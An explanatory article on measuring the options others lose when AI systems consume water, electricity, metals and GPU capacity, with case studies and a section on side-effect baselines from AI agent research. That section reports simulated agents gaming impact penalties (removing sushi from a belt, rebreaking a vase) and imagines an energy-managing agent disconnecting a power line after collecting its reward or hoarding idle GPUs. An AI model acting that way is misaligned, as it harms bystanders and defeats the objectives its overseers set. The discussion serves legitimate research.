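# Accounting for the future options an AI system's resource use takes from others

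## What it means for an AI system to use up other people's options

An artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a computer program that a developer trains on large amounts of data and then runs to answer people's requests. Both stages take place in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. The most important parts of these servers are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. GPUs need electricity and cooling, and cooling often needs water. The hardware also contains mined metals such as copper, and the power stations that supply the electricity may burn gas or coal, which releases carbon dioxide. Other people could have used most of these resources. For example, the water could have gone to a farmer, the electricity to a clinic, and the copper to a later manufacturer.

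A foreclosed option is something that other people, alive now or born later, could have done or had if an AI system had not used a resource. Accounting for foreclosed options is more demanding than listing the resources used, because it requires comparing what people can do with what they could have done without that use. For example, a tally of litres would be the same whether the system took ten thousand litres of water from a river in flood or from a village well in a dry August. Taking it from the river may deprive nobody of anything, but taking it from the well may cause several families to lose their vegetables.

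*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national AI data centres in poorer countries, argues that water used to cool servers is unavailable for farming or drinking, and that power used for GPUs does not reach households or schools. It puts the water consumption of India's data centres at roughly 150 billion litres in 2024, drawn from the same river basins that supply the country's irrigation. It calls the allocation of electricity zero-sum in Bangladesh, where power rationing is already common. That description fits a grid with a fixed supply, but it fits less well where revenue from a data centre pays for a new power station or power line, since the neighbours may then lose nothing. Whoever draws up the account therefore has to find out whether the supply is fixed or will expand.

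### A model's footprint and an agent's purchases

Such an account usually covers a model's footprint, meaning everything its developer and users draw on to build, train and run it. People decide what to acquire, and the model itself acquires nothing. A manager, for example, orders the GPUs and signs the power contract. The main difficulty is measuring the inputs and dividing them among models, because one server may run many models over its life.

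An AI agent raises a different problem because it can reserve resources without using them. An agent is a system that takes its own actions to complete a task someone has set, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or access to a cloud provider. Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to finish a batch of simulations by Friday, and the agent rents every free GPU in the region, including some it never switches on. Another research group then can't rent any that week. Measuring electricity use would capture little of this effect, because an idle GPU draws little power but is as unavailable to the other group as one running at full load.

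People usually work out a model's footprint afterwards, from bills and logs. But the agent can rent fewer machines and finish later, so its operator can estimate beforehand what others would lose and limit what the agent may take. The agent's own model also runs on GPUs, and that model's footprint belongs in the same account.

### Four kinds of resource

What other people lose depends on what happens to a resource after someone uses it. Life cycle assessment, a standard method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from mining to disposal, already has terms for this. Sonderegger, Dewulf and colleagues (2017), in *Towards harmonizing natural resources as an area of protection*, reviewed the field for a United Nations initiative and sorted natural resources into stocks, funds and flows. Stocks such as ores and fossil fuels form so slowly that people can exhaust them. Funds such as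 fish renew themselves, but people can still exhaust them by taking too much. People can use flows such as sunlight only when and where they occur. Using a stock or a fund can do lasting damage to the resource, while using a flow only increases competition for it at the time. Land surface fits awkwardly into the scheme because people occupy it without depleting it.

A slightly different grouping is more useful for AI systems. An aquifer that takes centuries to refill can be grouped with ore deposits, because it is much like one for the people who pump it. Occupation covers things people have built, such as chips and grid connections, as well as land. The atmosphere needs its own category because emissions use it up by filling it. Sonderegger and colleagues note that some definitions of natural resources include sinks such as the atmosphere and others don't. Existing assessment methods mostly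 count emissions as harm to health and ecosystems rather than as use of a resource.

| Kind | Examples | What use does to the resource | What other people may lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock | Copper ore, natural gas, slow-filling aquifers | Leaves lastingly less of it (depletion) | Later use of that amount, or cheap access to it |
| Flow | Midday solar power, river run-off | Nothing lasting: the flow passes whether or not anyone uses it | Use at that place and moment, if anyone wanted it |
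| Capacity | GPUs, factory lines, grid connections, land | Ties it up for a time and then frees it (occupation) | Their turn during that time |
| Sink | The atmosphere | Fills it | Room for their own emissions, or the stable climate that they relied on |

The rows are not sharply separated, and Sonderegger and colleagues treat the exact division between stocks, funds and flows as an open question. River run-off is a flow, for example, but the Aral Sea was a body of water that people depleted. Two data centres could therefore report the same water consumption and belong in different rows. Metals are hard to classify for another reason. The copper atoms in a server survive its use, and if a recycler recovers them, the server has tied them up only temporarily. The loss becomes lasting through dissipation, when a material is scattered so thinly that nobody can recover it at reasonable cost.

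### One hour on a GPU

A GPU running for one hour might draw, in round numbers, one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. If a gas-fired power station raises its output to supply that electricity and converts half of the fuel's energy, it burns about a fifth of a cubic metre of gas and releases about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Nobody can burn that gas again, so later buyers have slightly less available. The carbon dioxide affects many more people. If governments hold to a limit on warming, someone else has to emit 0.4 kilograms less; if they do not, the world becomes very slightly warmer.

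At noon on a bright spring day, the grid operator may be switching off solar panels because nobody can take their power. Running the GPU then takes no electricity from anyone else, since those panels would have stood idle. But if a half-empty battery nearby could have stored that power, someone loses most of a kilowatt-hour that evening. Data centre operators have some control over which of these cases applies. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that they can time flexible computing to match low-carbon electricity. They can also choose the cooling method. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes fresh water, while dry cooling saves water but needs more electricity, so choosing dry cooling can leave more water in a neighbour's well but use more gas.

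A GPU that lasts three years has about 26,000 hours in it, so one hour of use accounts for only about one part in 26,000 of its material. Assuming the same lifespan, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, attributes 0.307 kilograms of copper to ten training runs combined. Using the GPU for an hour also takes up its capacity for that hour, which makes someone wait if there is a queue but deprives nobody if the GPU would otherwise have sat idle.

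AI data centres and phone makers compete for the same limited output of memory chips. The market research firm IDC reported in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that phone shipments had fallen to 255.3 million in the quarter, and blamed an "AI-led memory crisis" in which memory costs had risen by about 350% in a year. Shipments of cheap phones are falling fastest. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025. IDC forecasts about 180 million for 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

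Those figures do not count foreclosed options directly. Some buyers will pay more for a similar phone, others will keep their old one for longer, and IDC also mentions high costs for other components. But the figures do show how occupying a resource temporarily can cause a lasting loss. The factories remain, and their output can go back to phones when AI demand eases or new lines open, though IDC does not expect a recovery before 2028. A recovery would not restore the year of use lost by a person who could not afford a phone in 2027.

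### What later generations should be able to do

The idea that using resources forecloses options has a history in the debate over sustainable development. In 1987 a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The commission gave overriding priority to the essential needs of the world's poor. It accepted that burning fuel and mining ore leave less for later generations, but did not conclude that people should stop. It wanted the pace to depend on how critical the resource is, whether technology can slow its depletion and how likely substitutes are, and it added that depletion "should foreclose as few future options as possible". It also held that concern for fairness between generations must logically extend to fairness within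 each one, so a household that loses its water this year and one that loses it in 2100 both count.

In a 1991 lecture, *Sustainability: An Economist's Perspective*, the economist Robert Solow described our obligation to future generations as leaving them "the option or the capacity to be as well off as we are", an idea he elaborated on the following year (Solow 1992). On this view, each generation must preserve a general capacity to produce well-being. Most natural resources matter for what they do, so a generation may use them up if it leaves later generations something else that is as useful. Solow allowed exceptions for unique places such as Yosemite, but thought them rare.

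The two definitions can lead to different judgments of the same project. For example, a data centre might empty a poor district's aquifer while its profits pay for laboratories and universities elsewhere. The country as a whole may keep its capacity to produce well-being, which is enough to meet Solow's definition. The Brundtland commission's definition, however, gives priority to the essential needs of the people in the district.

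Economists usually describe this in terms of capital, a stock that yields goods or services over time. They distinguish natural capital, such as ores, aquifers, forests and a stable climate, from produced capital, which people make, such as machines, buildings and software. GPUs and trained models are both produced capital, though GPUs contain materials that were once natural capital.

Weak sustainability is the view that people may run down natural capital if other capital of equal value replaces it, while strong sustainability is the view that they must keep some natural capital because nothing can replace it. Farley (2012), in *Natural Capital*, illustrates the weak version with the Amazon, whose clearance could count as sustainable if later generations received roads and buildings of equal value. Farley favours the strong version and picked an example that makes the weak one look bad.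 The strong version need not forbid all mining, since it protects only what is essential and has no substitute. In accounting for an AI system's resource use, a supporter of weak sustainability could set the value of the trained model against all the natural capital that went into it. A supporter of strong sustainability would first take out whatever nothing can replace, which might well include a stable climate.

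### Why the same meter readings can give different accounts

People can agree on how much electricity and water an AI system has used and still disagree about what options future people have lost. Much depends on how well other things can substitute for what was used. Resources for the Future's *the difficulty in defining sustainability* contrasts the economist Julian Simon, who pointed out that people have so far escaped scarcity through substitutes and ingenuity, with the ecologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich and the economist Herman Daly, who thought that human pressure on nature had already gone too far.

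Technological change makes the estimate even harder. A better process may make the copper lost today unimportant, but efficiency also lowers the cost of a service, which can raise demand for it. *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026) applies this effect, the Jevons paradox, to AI, where using fewer resources per request may not reduce total use.

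Discounting scales down future losses by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A loss of 100 a century from now counts as about 37 at a rate of 1% a year, and as less than 1 at 5%. Solow used a discount rate in his own argument but admitted he wondered why he should allow one at all.

The last dispute is over whether capital is the right thing to count. Its monetary value depends on what people can pay, and Farley reports the objection that this leaves out the preferences of the poor. A rise in the world's total capital does little for a family whose well has run dry. Someone who finds these objections decisive would rather record what particular people can still do.

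No single standard covers all of this. Sonderegger and colleagues found no life cycle assessment method that covers every category of natural resource and also links use to a change in what remains available. Studies of AI also have gaps. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), for instance, covers energy, carbon and metal depletion over the life of the hardware, but not the effects on neighbours' water supplies or other buyers' access to chips.

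Accounting for foreclosed options therefore requires methods from several fields. Life cycle assessment supplies the list of inputs and the factors that convert them into depletion. Resource economics offers ways to value what people take out of the ground, and national accounting offers a way to record that value. Solow proposed deducting from a country's net product the value of each unit extracted, minus the cost of extracting one more. These fields offer little help with an agent that rents GPUs and leaves them idle. The closest tools for that case come from research on the side effects of AI agents, in which researchers estimate how well someone could still achieve other goals after the agent has acted.

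## Deciding whose options count and what to compare with

Before measuring anything, an analyst has to decide what to protect, whose losses to record and which alternative state of the world to compare with the actual one. Depending on these choices, two analysts can both calculate correctly and still reach different figures for the carbon dioxide from the same hour at the same data centre, one zero and the other 600 tonnes.

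### What to protect

Researchers have already agreed on an answer for minerals. An initiative hosted by the United Nations set up a task force of 62 members, mostly from universities, industry and consultancies, to sort out 27 competing methods of assessing mineral use. Berger, Sonderegger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mineral resources in life cycle impact assessment* that the methods differ partly because their developers disagreed about what is worth protecting. Some wanted to protect the ore itself, others its usefulness to people, and others human welfare in general. The task force settled on protecting "the potential to make use of the value" that minerals can have for people in the technosphere, meaning the world of machines, buildings and other human products. It defines damage as any reduction of that potential through human activity.

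Under this definition, mining copper is not yet a loss, because the task force also counts recoverable metal in products as a resource. Berger and colleagues leave open whether very long occupation should count as a permanent loss. The definition covers only what minerals do for people, because most of the specialists surveyed beforehand cared more about that than about ecosystems. Someone who thinks a river matters in its own right would have to record damage to it separately.

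The same idea applies to other resources. An aquifer matters because people can drink from it and irrigate with it, and a grid connection matters because someone can run a workshop on it. A foreclosed option is a use that a particular person has lost.

The task force then listed seven questions about mineral use and divided them into two groups. "Inside-out" questions are about how our use affects the opportunities of future users, such as whether an AI developer's servers leave less copper for later manufacturers. "Outside-in" questions are about whether we will get what we need, such as whether an export ban could leave the developer without tantalum next year. Only inside-out questions concern other people's options. The task force recommended keeping outside-in questions out of environmental life cycle assessment and putting them in broader sustainability studies, although a minority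 of members disagreed.

According to Berger and colleagues, analysts often use a method for long-term depletion when they want to know about short-term supply. To show how much the choice of method matters, the task force applied all 27 methods to one kilometre of driving in an electric car. Gold dominated the result of the main long-term depletion method, though the car contains little of it, because gold is so rare in the earth's crust. Copper accounted for 13 to 31% of the total under the recommended inside-out methods, but for 5% at most under the outside-in ones. A developer could not use a low outside-in figure as proof that its servers take little copper from later users, because the figure would show only that the developer's own copper supply is fairly safe.

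### Who the others are

The people who lose options fall into three overlapping groups: neighbours who share a grid or an aquifer with the data centre, buyers anywhere in the world who compete for the same chips or power contracts, and later generations. The system's users may also belong to these groups. If a villager loses well water but benefits from using the chatbot, the accounting should record the loss before offsetting any of it against the benefit.

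By choosing a time horizon, an analyst often chooses among these groups without noticing. Of the methods the mineral task force recommends, the main one for depletion covers the next decades to hundreds of years and concerns future users. A variant that counts only the ore worth mining today covers the next few decades and concerns the next few generations. The methods for political supply risks concern people buying now.

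If an analyst looks one month ahead, the main losses are the dry well and the research group that cannot rent a GPU, and copper hardly matters. Over two centuries, the month without GPUs becomes negligible, while scattered metals and carbon dioxide in the air matter more. An analyst who uses only the long horizon leaves out the neighbours without arguing that they don't matter. The Brundtland commission asked for fairness to people alive now as well as to later generations. To provide it, the analyst can report separate accounts for several horizons, such as one year, twenty years and two hundred.

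### A share of the burden or a change in it

An attributional life cycle assessment estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential one estimates how making and using the product changes those burdens (Ekvall, 2020, *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*).

The two approaches need different data. For electricity, an attributional analyst multiplies the amount used by the average burden per kilowatt-hour of the whole supply. A consequential analyst needs the burden of marginal electricity, which comes from the plants that respond to the extra demand. If the new demand is large enough to change which plants run, Ekvall recommends modelling the whole change instead of scaling up the effect of a small one. This applies to a data centre that draws as much power as a city, whereas the marginal figure is enough for an hour on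 one GPU.

A consequential result can also be negative. Ekvall gives the example of a Swedish plant that produces both heat and electricity. The plant emits carbon dioxide, but its electricity replaces output from other power stations. An attributional analyst would ignore the replacement and divide the plant's emissions between its heat and its electricity.

Averages are easier to find, which *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives as a main reason why most academic studies use them. They are reasonable for dividing up a known total but can mislead someone choosing a site. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses annual averages for its own totals but recommends consequential methods for deciding where and when to run a new data centre.

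Contracts make the attributional approach even less reliable. Ekvall describes using a power plant's own data as reasonable attributional practice when a contract names that plant. But a data centre can contract for clean power while the previous buyer switches to dirty power, leaving every power station's output unchanged. Chen, Nematkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Carbon-Aware Data Center Workload Allocation*, call this contract reshuffling. They used a standard test grid to model a company that moves AI work to small data centres beside wind and solar farms. When the company knew each site's emissions in advance, the emissions attributed to its work fell by about 17%, but the whole system's emissions fell by less than 0.1%. The physical reductions were larger when ordinary customers had already secured more of their power under long contracts, because that left less to reshuffle.

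A different weakness of the consequential approach is that the analyst has to predict who will respond. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) models large new loads on the United States grid, first with a fixed set of power plants and then with the option of building more. With the fixed set, existing coal and gas plants generate much of the extra electricity. When the model can add plants, 25 gigawatts of new load leads to 11.3 gigawatts of new solar, 7.5 of gas and 0.3 of wind, and beyond 50 gigawatts of load, gas dominates the new construction. The time horizon matters here too, because the fixed set is closer to what happens next year, while the version with new plants is closer to what happens over a decade.

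### Three baselines from research on AI agents

Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents have had to solve a similar problem. They train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward, and they subtract a penalty when it disturbs its surroundings unnecessarily. The penalty depends on a baseline and on a measure of how far the actual world differs from it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines on small simulated grids.

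The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. That change is irreversible, so the agent gets a penalty for something it didn't do. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

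The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the person eats in that world too. But in another simulation, a vase is on the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would break, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

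Researchers call this offsetting, and they sometimes want it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks something over. They conclude that an agent should undo the means it used but not the result the task was meant to achieve, and that no existing baseline distinguishes the two. Undoing a change late can also cause new harm because, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, other people may have made plans that depend on it.

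Doing nothing also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as an action equivalent to switching the agent off for a moment, but mention the alternative of never deploying the agent. The choice makes a large difference for a data centre, because an idle one still holds a grid connection that would be free if nobody had built the centre.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Each action incurs a penalty only once, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt. This baseline passed both the sushi and the vase tests, but it misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Researchers can correct this by forecasting what would follow from each action. Even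 then, an agent that has opened a door has no reason to close it, because the open door has become the default, as Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), pointed out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

Stepwise inaction also works badly when stopping is dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues consider finding a safe baseline for such tasks an open problem.

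All three baselines describe what happens by default, and Vika stresses that they are not meant to describe what ought to happen. This limits their use in accounting for other people's options. If a factory would otherwise have emptied an aquifer, a data centre that takes the same water first leaves the villagers no worse off than inaction would have. But the villagers may have had a better claim to the water than the factory or the data centre.

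### One nuclear plant under every baseline

Suppose a new data centre buys the whole 1,000-megawatt output of a nuclear plant that supplied a city. Gas plants raise their output to replace the city's lost supply. At the rates used earlier for a GPU, they burn an extra 200,000 cubic metres of gas and emit 400 more tonnes of carbon dioxide every hour. In the same year, a drought cuts the output of a hydroelectric dam by 500 megawatts. Gas plants fill that gap too, which adds 200 tonnes an hour. After these changes, gas supplies half of the grid's electricity, and sources that burn nothing supply the rest.

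| Comparison | Carbon dioxide charged to the data centre per hour | What the figure misses or wrongly includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributional, using the contract | 0 tonnes | Misses the city's switch to gas |
| Attributional, using the grid average | 200 tonnes | Spreads the extra gas over every customer |
| Consequential | 400 tonnes | Depends on a forecast of which plants respond |
| Starting state | 600 tonnes | Includes the effect of the drought |
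| Inaction | 400 tonnes | Depends on a guess about the world without the data centre |
| Stepwise inaction, on the day of signing, with a forecast | 400 tonnes for each hour of the contract | Gives no credit for ending the contract early |
| Stepwise inaction, on any later day | 0 tonnes | Treats the extra gas as normal |

The figures leave out mining, fuel processing and construction, so zero here means only that the nuclear plant burns no fossil fuel.

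The faults seen in the simulations also occur in this example. If an AI agent managed the centre's power and faced a penalty based on the starting state, it could lower the penalty by keeping the city's residents from installing electric heating, because the heating would also raise gas use. Suppose instead that the agent is penalised under the inaction baseline for every difference from the world without it, and earns a one-off reward for getting a new power line into service. It does better by disconnecting the line once it has the reward, even if the line relieves shortages in the city. Under stepwise inaction, the agent gains nothing by later buying wind power and returning the nuclear output to the city.

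The consequential and inaction figures agree because both compare the actual world with one that lacks the data centre. Both therefore depend on what would have happened without it. If the nuclear plant's owner had been about to close it for lack of customers, gas would have served the city anyway, and the 400 tonnes would fall to zero. An honest account therefore has to state what its author thinks would have happened to the plant. Inaction is still the baseline that fits the definition of a foreclosed option, but stepwise inaction with a forecast is more practical for an agent deciding on its next purchase.

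Real contracts include both sorts. Utility Dive reported on a plan for a nuclear plant, owned mostly by Talen Energy, to supply an Amazon data centre directly. The independent market monitor for PJM, the grid operator for thirteen eastern states and the District of Columbia, asked federal regulators to reject the plan or hold hearings, and wanted PJM to analyse the effects of removing so much generation from the market. By contrast, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) describes 20-year contracts with Google and Amazon that support almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansion at nuclear plants. If the expansion would not have happened without these contracts, no earlier customer loses that power. Constellation's chief executive still called existing plants the "bedrock" of data centre supply (Howland, 2026, *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*).

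### Losses that pass through prices and queues

In the nuclear example, the city still has electricity, but its residents may pay more for it. In PJM, a forecast of future use was enough to raise what other people pay. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a later year, and customers pay for those promises through their bills. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* reports the market monitor's estimate that data centres not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction. Over three auctions, forecast data centre demand above the existing level added $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total cost.

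In a September 2026 report, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission attributed rising prices in the region to data centres, wider electrification, the closure of old power stations and the slow arrival of new ones. To estimate the data centres' share, we therefore need an inaction baseline, in which the data centres are absent but all the other pressures continue.

Economists have good reasons for leaving such losses out. A higher price moves money from buyers to sellers, so power station owners gain what customers lose. Every purchase also raises prices a little, so counting these losses would mean treating a family that buys bread as a burden on all other bread buyers. It could also count the same loss twice, since the extra gas burned for the city may be part of the reason for the higher bill. High prices also attract new supply. P3 (2026), a group of power producers in the PJM region,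 lists over 12,000 megawatts of expected additions following the July 2024 auctions, including expansions of existing plants and a gas plant in Illinois whose owner dropped plans to close it.

The case for counting price effects starts from the fact that options belong to particular people, so a power company's profit does not heat the home of a tenant who has turned the radiators off. When supply is fixed for a time, somebody has to use less, usually the people who can least afford the higher price. Leaving out price effects would also exclude most competing buyers, including people who could not afford a phone when AI demand made memory chips more expensive. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that one-year price signals alone are not enough to attract the investment needed for new supply. P3's list does not refute this, because expected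 projects supply nothing until they open, and one of the nuclear expansions on it will not enter service until 2029.

Queues are harder to dismiss as transfers. If a data centre takes the last free capacity on a local line and a factory has to wait two years for an upgrade, no seller receives the factory's lost production. Regulators can decide who waits. In November 2025, the Market Monitor for the grid operator PJM (2025) asked federal regulators to rule that PJM may connect large new data centres only when it can serve them reliably, which would put the delay on the data centres. The monitor has also recommended that data centres bring their own new generation. The American Public Power Association reports that, according to the monitor's analysis, this would limit or remove the effect of uncertain demand forecasts on other customers.

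The objections about transfers and double counting are much weaker if the account records what people stop doing and leaves the price increase out of the total. If a household heats one room instead of three because power has become more expensive, the account records the two unheated rooms. It records a train journey if the household gives one up to pay the higher bill. The sellers' gains can be listed alongside these entries, naming who received them.

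## Listing the energy, water, materials and hardware used

After settling the baseline, the analyst lists what the AI system physically used, in kilowatt-hours, litres, kilograms and hours of machine time. The list has to cover the hardware from mining to disposal, because a data centre's electricity bill leaves out the copper in its servers and the water used to make its chips.

| Stage | What goes on the list | Usual source of figures | Common gap |
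| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and refining | Ore, fuel, water, land | Databases of average burdens | The actual mine |
| Chip making and assembly | Electricity, very pure water, metals, gases | Average burden per square centimetre of chip | Manufacturers' own data |
| Building the site | Concrete, steel, cooling and power equipment, land | Construction records | Often the whole building |
| Research and training | Electricity, cooling water, GPU-hours | Meters and job logs | Failed runs |
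| Answering users | The same, for as long as the model is in service | Server logs | Users' own devices |
| Disposal | Transport, recycling energy, lost metals | Very little | Nearly everything |

The figures for training and using AI systems are much better than those for manufacturing and disposing of the hardware. A supercomputer's operator can read a meter and count the hours each project ran, but hardly anyone outside the chip industry knows how much water or metal went into a particular GPU. Mistral AI reports in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) that nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory for GPUs, so it had to approximate their manufacture, which makes up a significant part of its totals. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues left out disposal because they had no reliable data. This gap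 is serious for later generations because how owners dispose of a server largely determines whether its metals dissipate.

### Dividing a shared machine by GPU-hours

The GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour, is the usual unit for dividing a data centre's burdens among the projects that share it. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) used it in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* to assess a model that a French consortium trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. The section they assessed has 1,456 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

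They first added up a year's emissions for that section. Electricity accounted for 223.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines greenhouse gases according to their warming effect. Manufacturing, leaking refrigerant and diesel for the backup generators added 194.2 tonnes. To get the yearly figure for manufacturing, they spread the servers over ten years, the storage over nine, the cooling system over 20 and the power equipment over 25. The GPUs worked for about 11.39 million hours in the year, which gives 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Training Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the year's work:

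574,564 GPU-hours × 36.7 grams per GPU-hour ≈ 21.1 tonnes

Anyone with the job logs can check this sum. But the method treats every GPU-hour alike, whether the chip is fully used or waiting for data, and it needs a rule for the hours when no project is using the GPUs. Léobet and colleagues divided the share for those idle hours among the projects that did run. If they had divided by all the hours in the year, the rate would have been 32.7 grams, and about 45 tonnes a year would not have been assigned to any project. If an AI agent rents GPUs and leaves them idle, the analyst should count the hours booked.

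Water is harder to divide because the whole supercomputer shares it. The site evaporates about 1,500 cubic metres a year, and Léobet and colleagues assigned 5% of this, or 76 cubic metres, to Lucie. But that 5% is Lucie's share of hours on the H100 section, which uses only 47% of the site's electricity, so a share based on electricity would be about 36 cubic metres. Neither figure includes the water that power stations consume. Léobet and colleagues quote a rate of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour from the utility EDF, which puts the water required for Lucie's electricity at roughly 450 cubic metres.

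The choice of database can matter as much as the measurements. Léobet and colleagues put emissions from French electricity in 2024 at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, while López-Rauhut and colleagues use 41 grams for the same country and year. López-Rauhut and colleagues also assume that generating this electricity uses 3.34 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, almost four times EDF's figure. Two French models that used the same amount of electricity could therefore have quite different reported emissions and water use.

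### Failed runs and early experiments

Léobet and colleagues counted only the documented training campaign and acknowledge that failed runs and earlier experiments would add an unknown amount. Researchers know how much such work added for another model, Moshi, which holds spoken conversations, because the laboratory Kyutai gave its records to López-Rauhut and colleagues. These included logs of 3,534 training runs for the more original parts of the model and overall figures for its more standard language component.

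The whole project took 3.26 million GPU-hours, or 372 years on a single GPU. Training the final versions took less than 4% of that. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, and failed runs took 10%. Another 11% went on safety analyses and on ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model with one feature changed to see how much that feature matters.

Moshi is an extreme case, because few people had tried anything like it and Kyutai had to run many of its experiments at full size. Final training took 15.5% of the computing used for its language component. Studies of other language models have reported shares between 18% and two-thirds. If Lucie's share is between 15.5% and two-thirds, the whole project would total 32 to 136 tonnes, compared with 21 tonnes for final training.

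It may be unfair to attribute to one model all the resources used in the research that preceded it. Kyutai will presumably reuse what it learned from Moshi's failures, so some of those resources should be counted toward later models. A single account for the whole laboratory would avoid dividing them among models.

### How long the hardware lasts and how busy it is

An analyst also has to decide how much of each server's manufacture to charge to a project. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimated how many hours a GPU works during its life, and used this to work out how much of its life Moshi had taken up:

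share of manufacturing = GPU-hours used ÷ (years of life × 8,760 hours × utilisation) × burden of making one GPU

Utilisation is the fraction of the hardware's life spent working. If a GPU lasts four years at 60% utilisation, it works for about 21,000 hours, so Moshi took up the whole working lives of about 155 GPUs. The researchers calculated the shares for memory, power supplies and other parts in a similar way, then repeated the calculation for other lifespans and utilisation rates. They measured depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent (kg Sb eq), a unit that weights each material by its scarcity.

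| Assumed life and utilisation | Whole GPU lives taken up | Depletion (kg Sb eq) | Carbon (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years, 30% | about 410 | 21.5 | 494 |
| 4 years, 60% (the study's main case) | about 155 | 8.2 | 319 |
| 6 years, 90% | about 70 | 3.8 | 260 |
| 8 years, 100% | about 47 | 2.6 | 245 |

Between the first row and the last, depletion falls by a factor of eight, but carbon falls only by half. Making the hardware causes almost all the depletion, while running it produces two-thirds of the carbon in the main case.

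López-Rauhut and colleagues point out that nobody can keep hardware busy 100% of the time, so the last row is only a lower limit. But the assumptions in published studies do differ this much. With the ten-year lifetime and 88% utilisation that Léobet and colleagues used for Lucie, Moshi's depletion would fall from 8.2 to about 2.4 kg Sb eq. Lucie's ten years include about four years of lighter work at the end, so 88% is probably too high for the whole period. An analyst preparing the account while a server is new can only guess when its owner will scrap it.

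An inventory that covers only GPUs would leave out most of the metal. In the main case, manufacturing accounted for 8 kg Sb eq, of which 2.9 came from power supplies, 2.0 from memory modules and 1.4 from GPUs. This comparison slightly overstates the other parts' share, because their figures include some fossil fuel depletion and the GPU figure does not.

### Mistral Large 2 and the cost of an answer

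Mistral AI assessed its commercial model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. It published totals up to January 2025 and figures for one 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat. A token is a word or part of a word. The figures exclude the user's own phone or computer. The last column below divides each total by the figure for one answer.

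| | Total by January 2025 | One 400-token answer | Answers that equal the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 20.4 kilotonnes | 1.14 g | about 18 billion |
| Water | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL | about 6 billion |
| Minerals and metals | 660 kg Sb eq | 0.16 mg Sb eq | about 4 billion |

It is unclear whether the totals cover training alone or training plus a large number of answers. Mistral AI introduces them as the footprint of training the model, but then describes them as its impacts "after 18 months of usage". Knowing how much of the total comes from use would settle the question, but Mistral AI suggests making that disclosure optional, while requiring developers to publish the impact of training and of each answer.

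All three rows would give the same number if the totals consisted only of answers like the one in the table. They differ because answering a user takes about three times as much water and four times as much metal per gram of carbon as in the totals. Cleaner electricity for Le Chat could be part of the reason. Servers answering users may also spend more time waiting, so that each answer accounts for a larger share of their manufacture. Anyone expressing the total as a number of answers therefore has to choose a resource first.

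The totals can include at most about 4 billion answers, because the metal for more answers than that would by itself exceed the total of 660 kg Sb eq. Those 4 billion answers would account for only about 23% of the carbon and 66% of the water. If Le Chat's figures are typical of how people used the model, at least three-quarters of the carbon came from something other than answering users, presumably mostly training.

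Mistral AI mentions that GPUs are sometimes in regions with water stress, but its single water total does not separate those regions from the rest. The 400-token answer is also a poor unit for newer uses of AI. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) reports that reasoning, video generation and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

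### More carbon per card, on thin evidence

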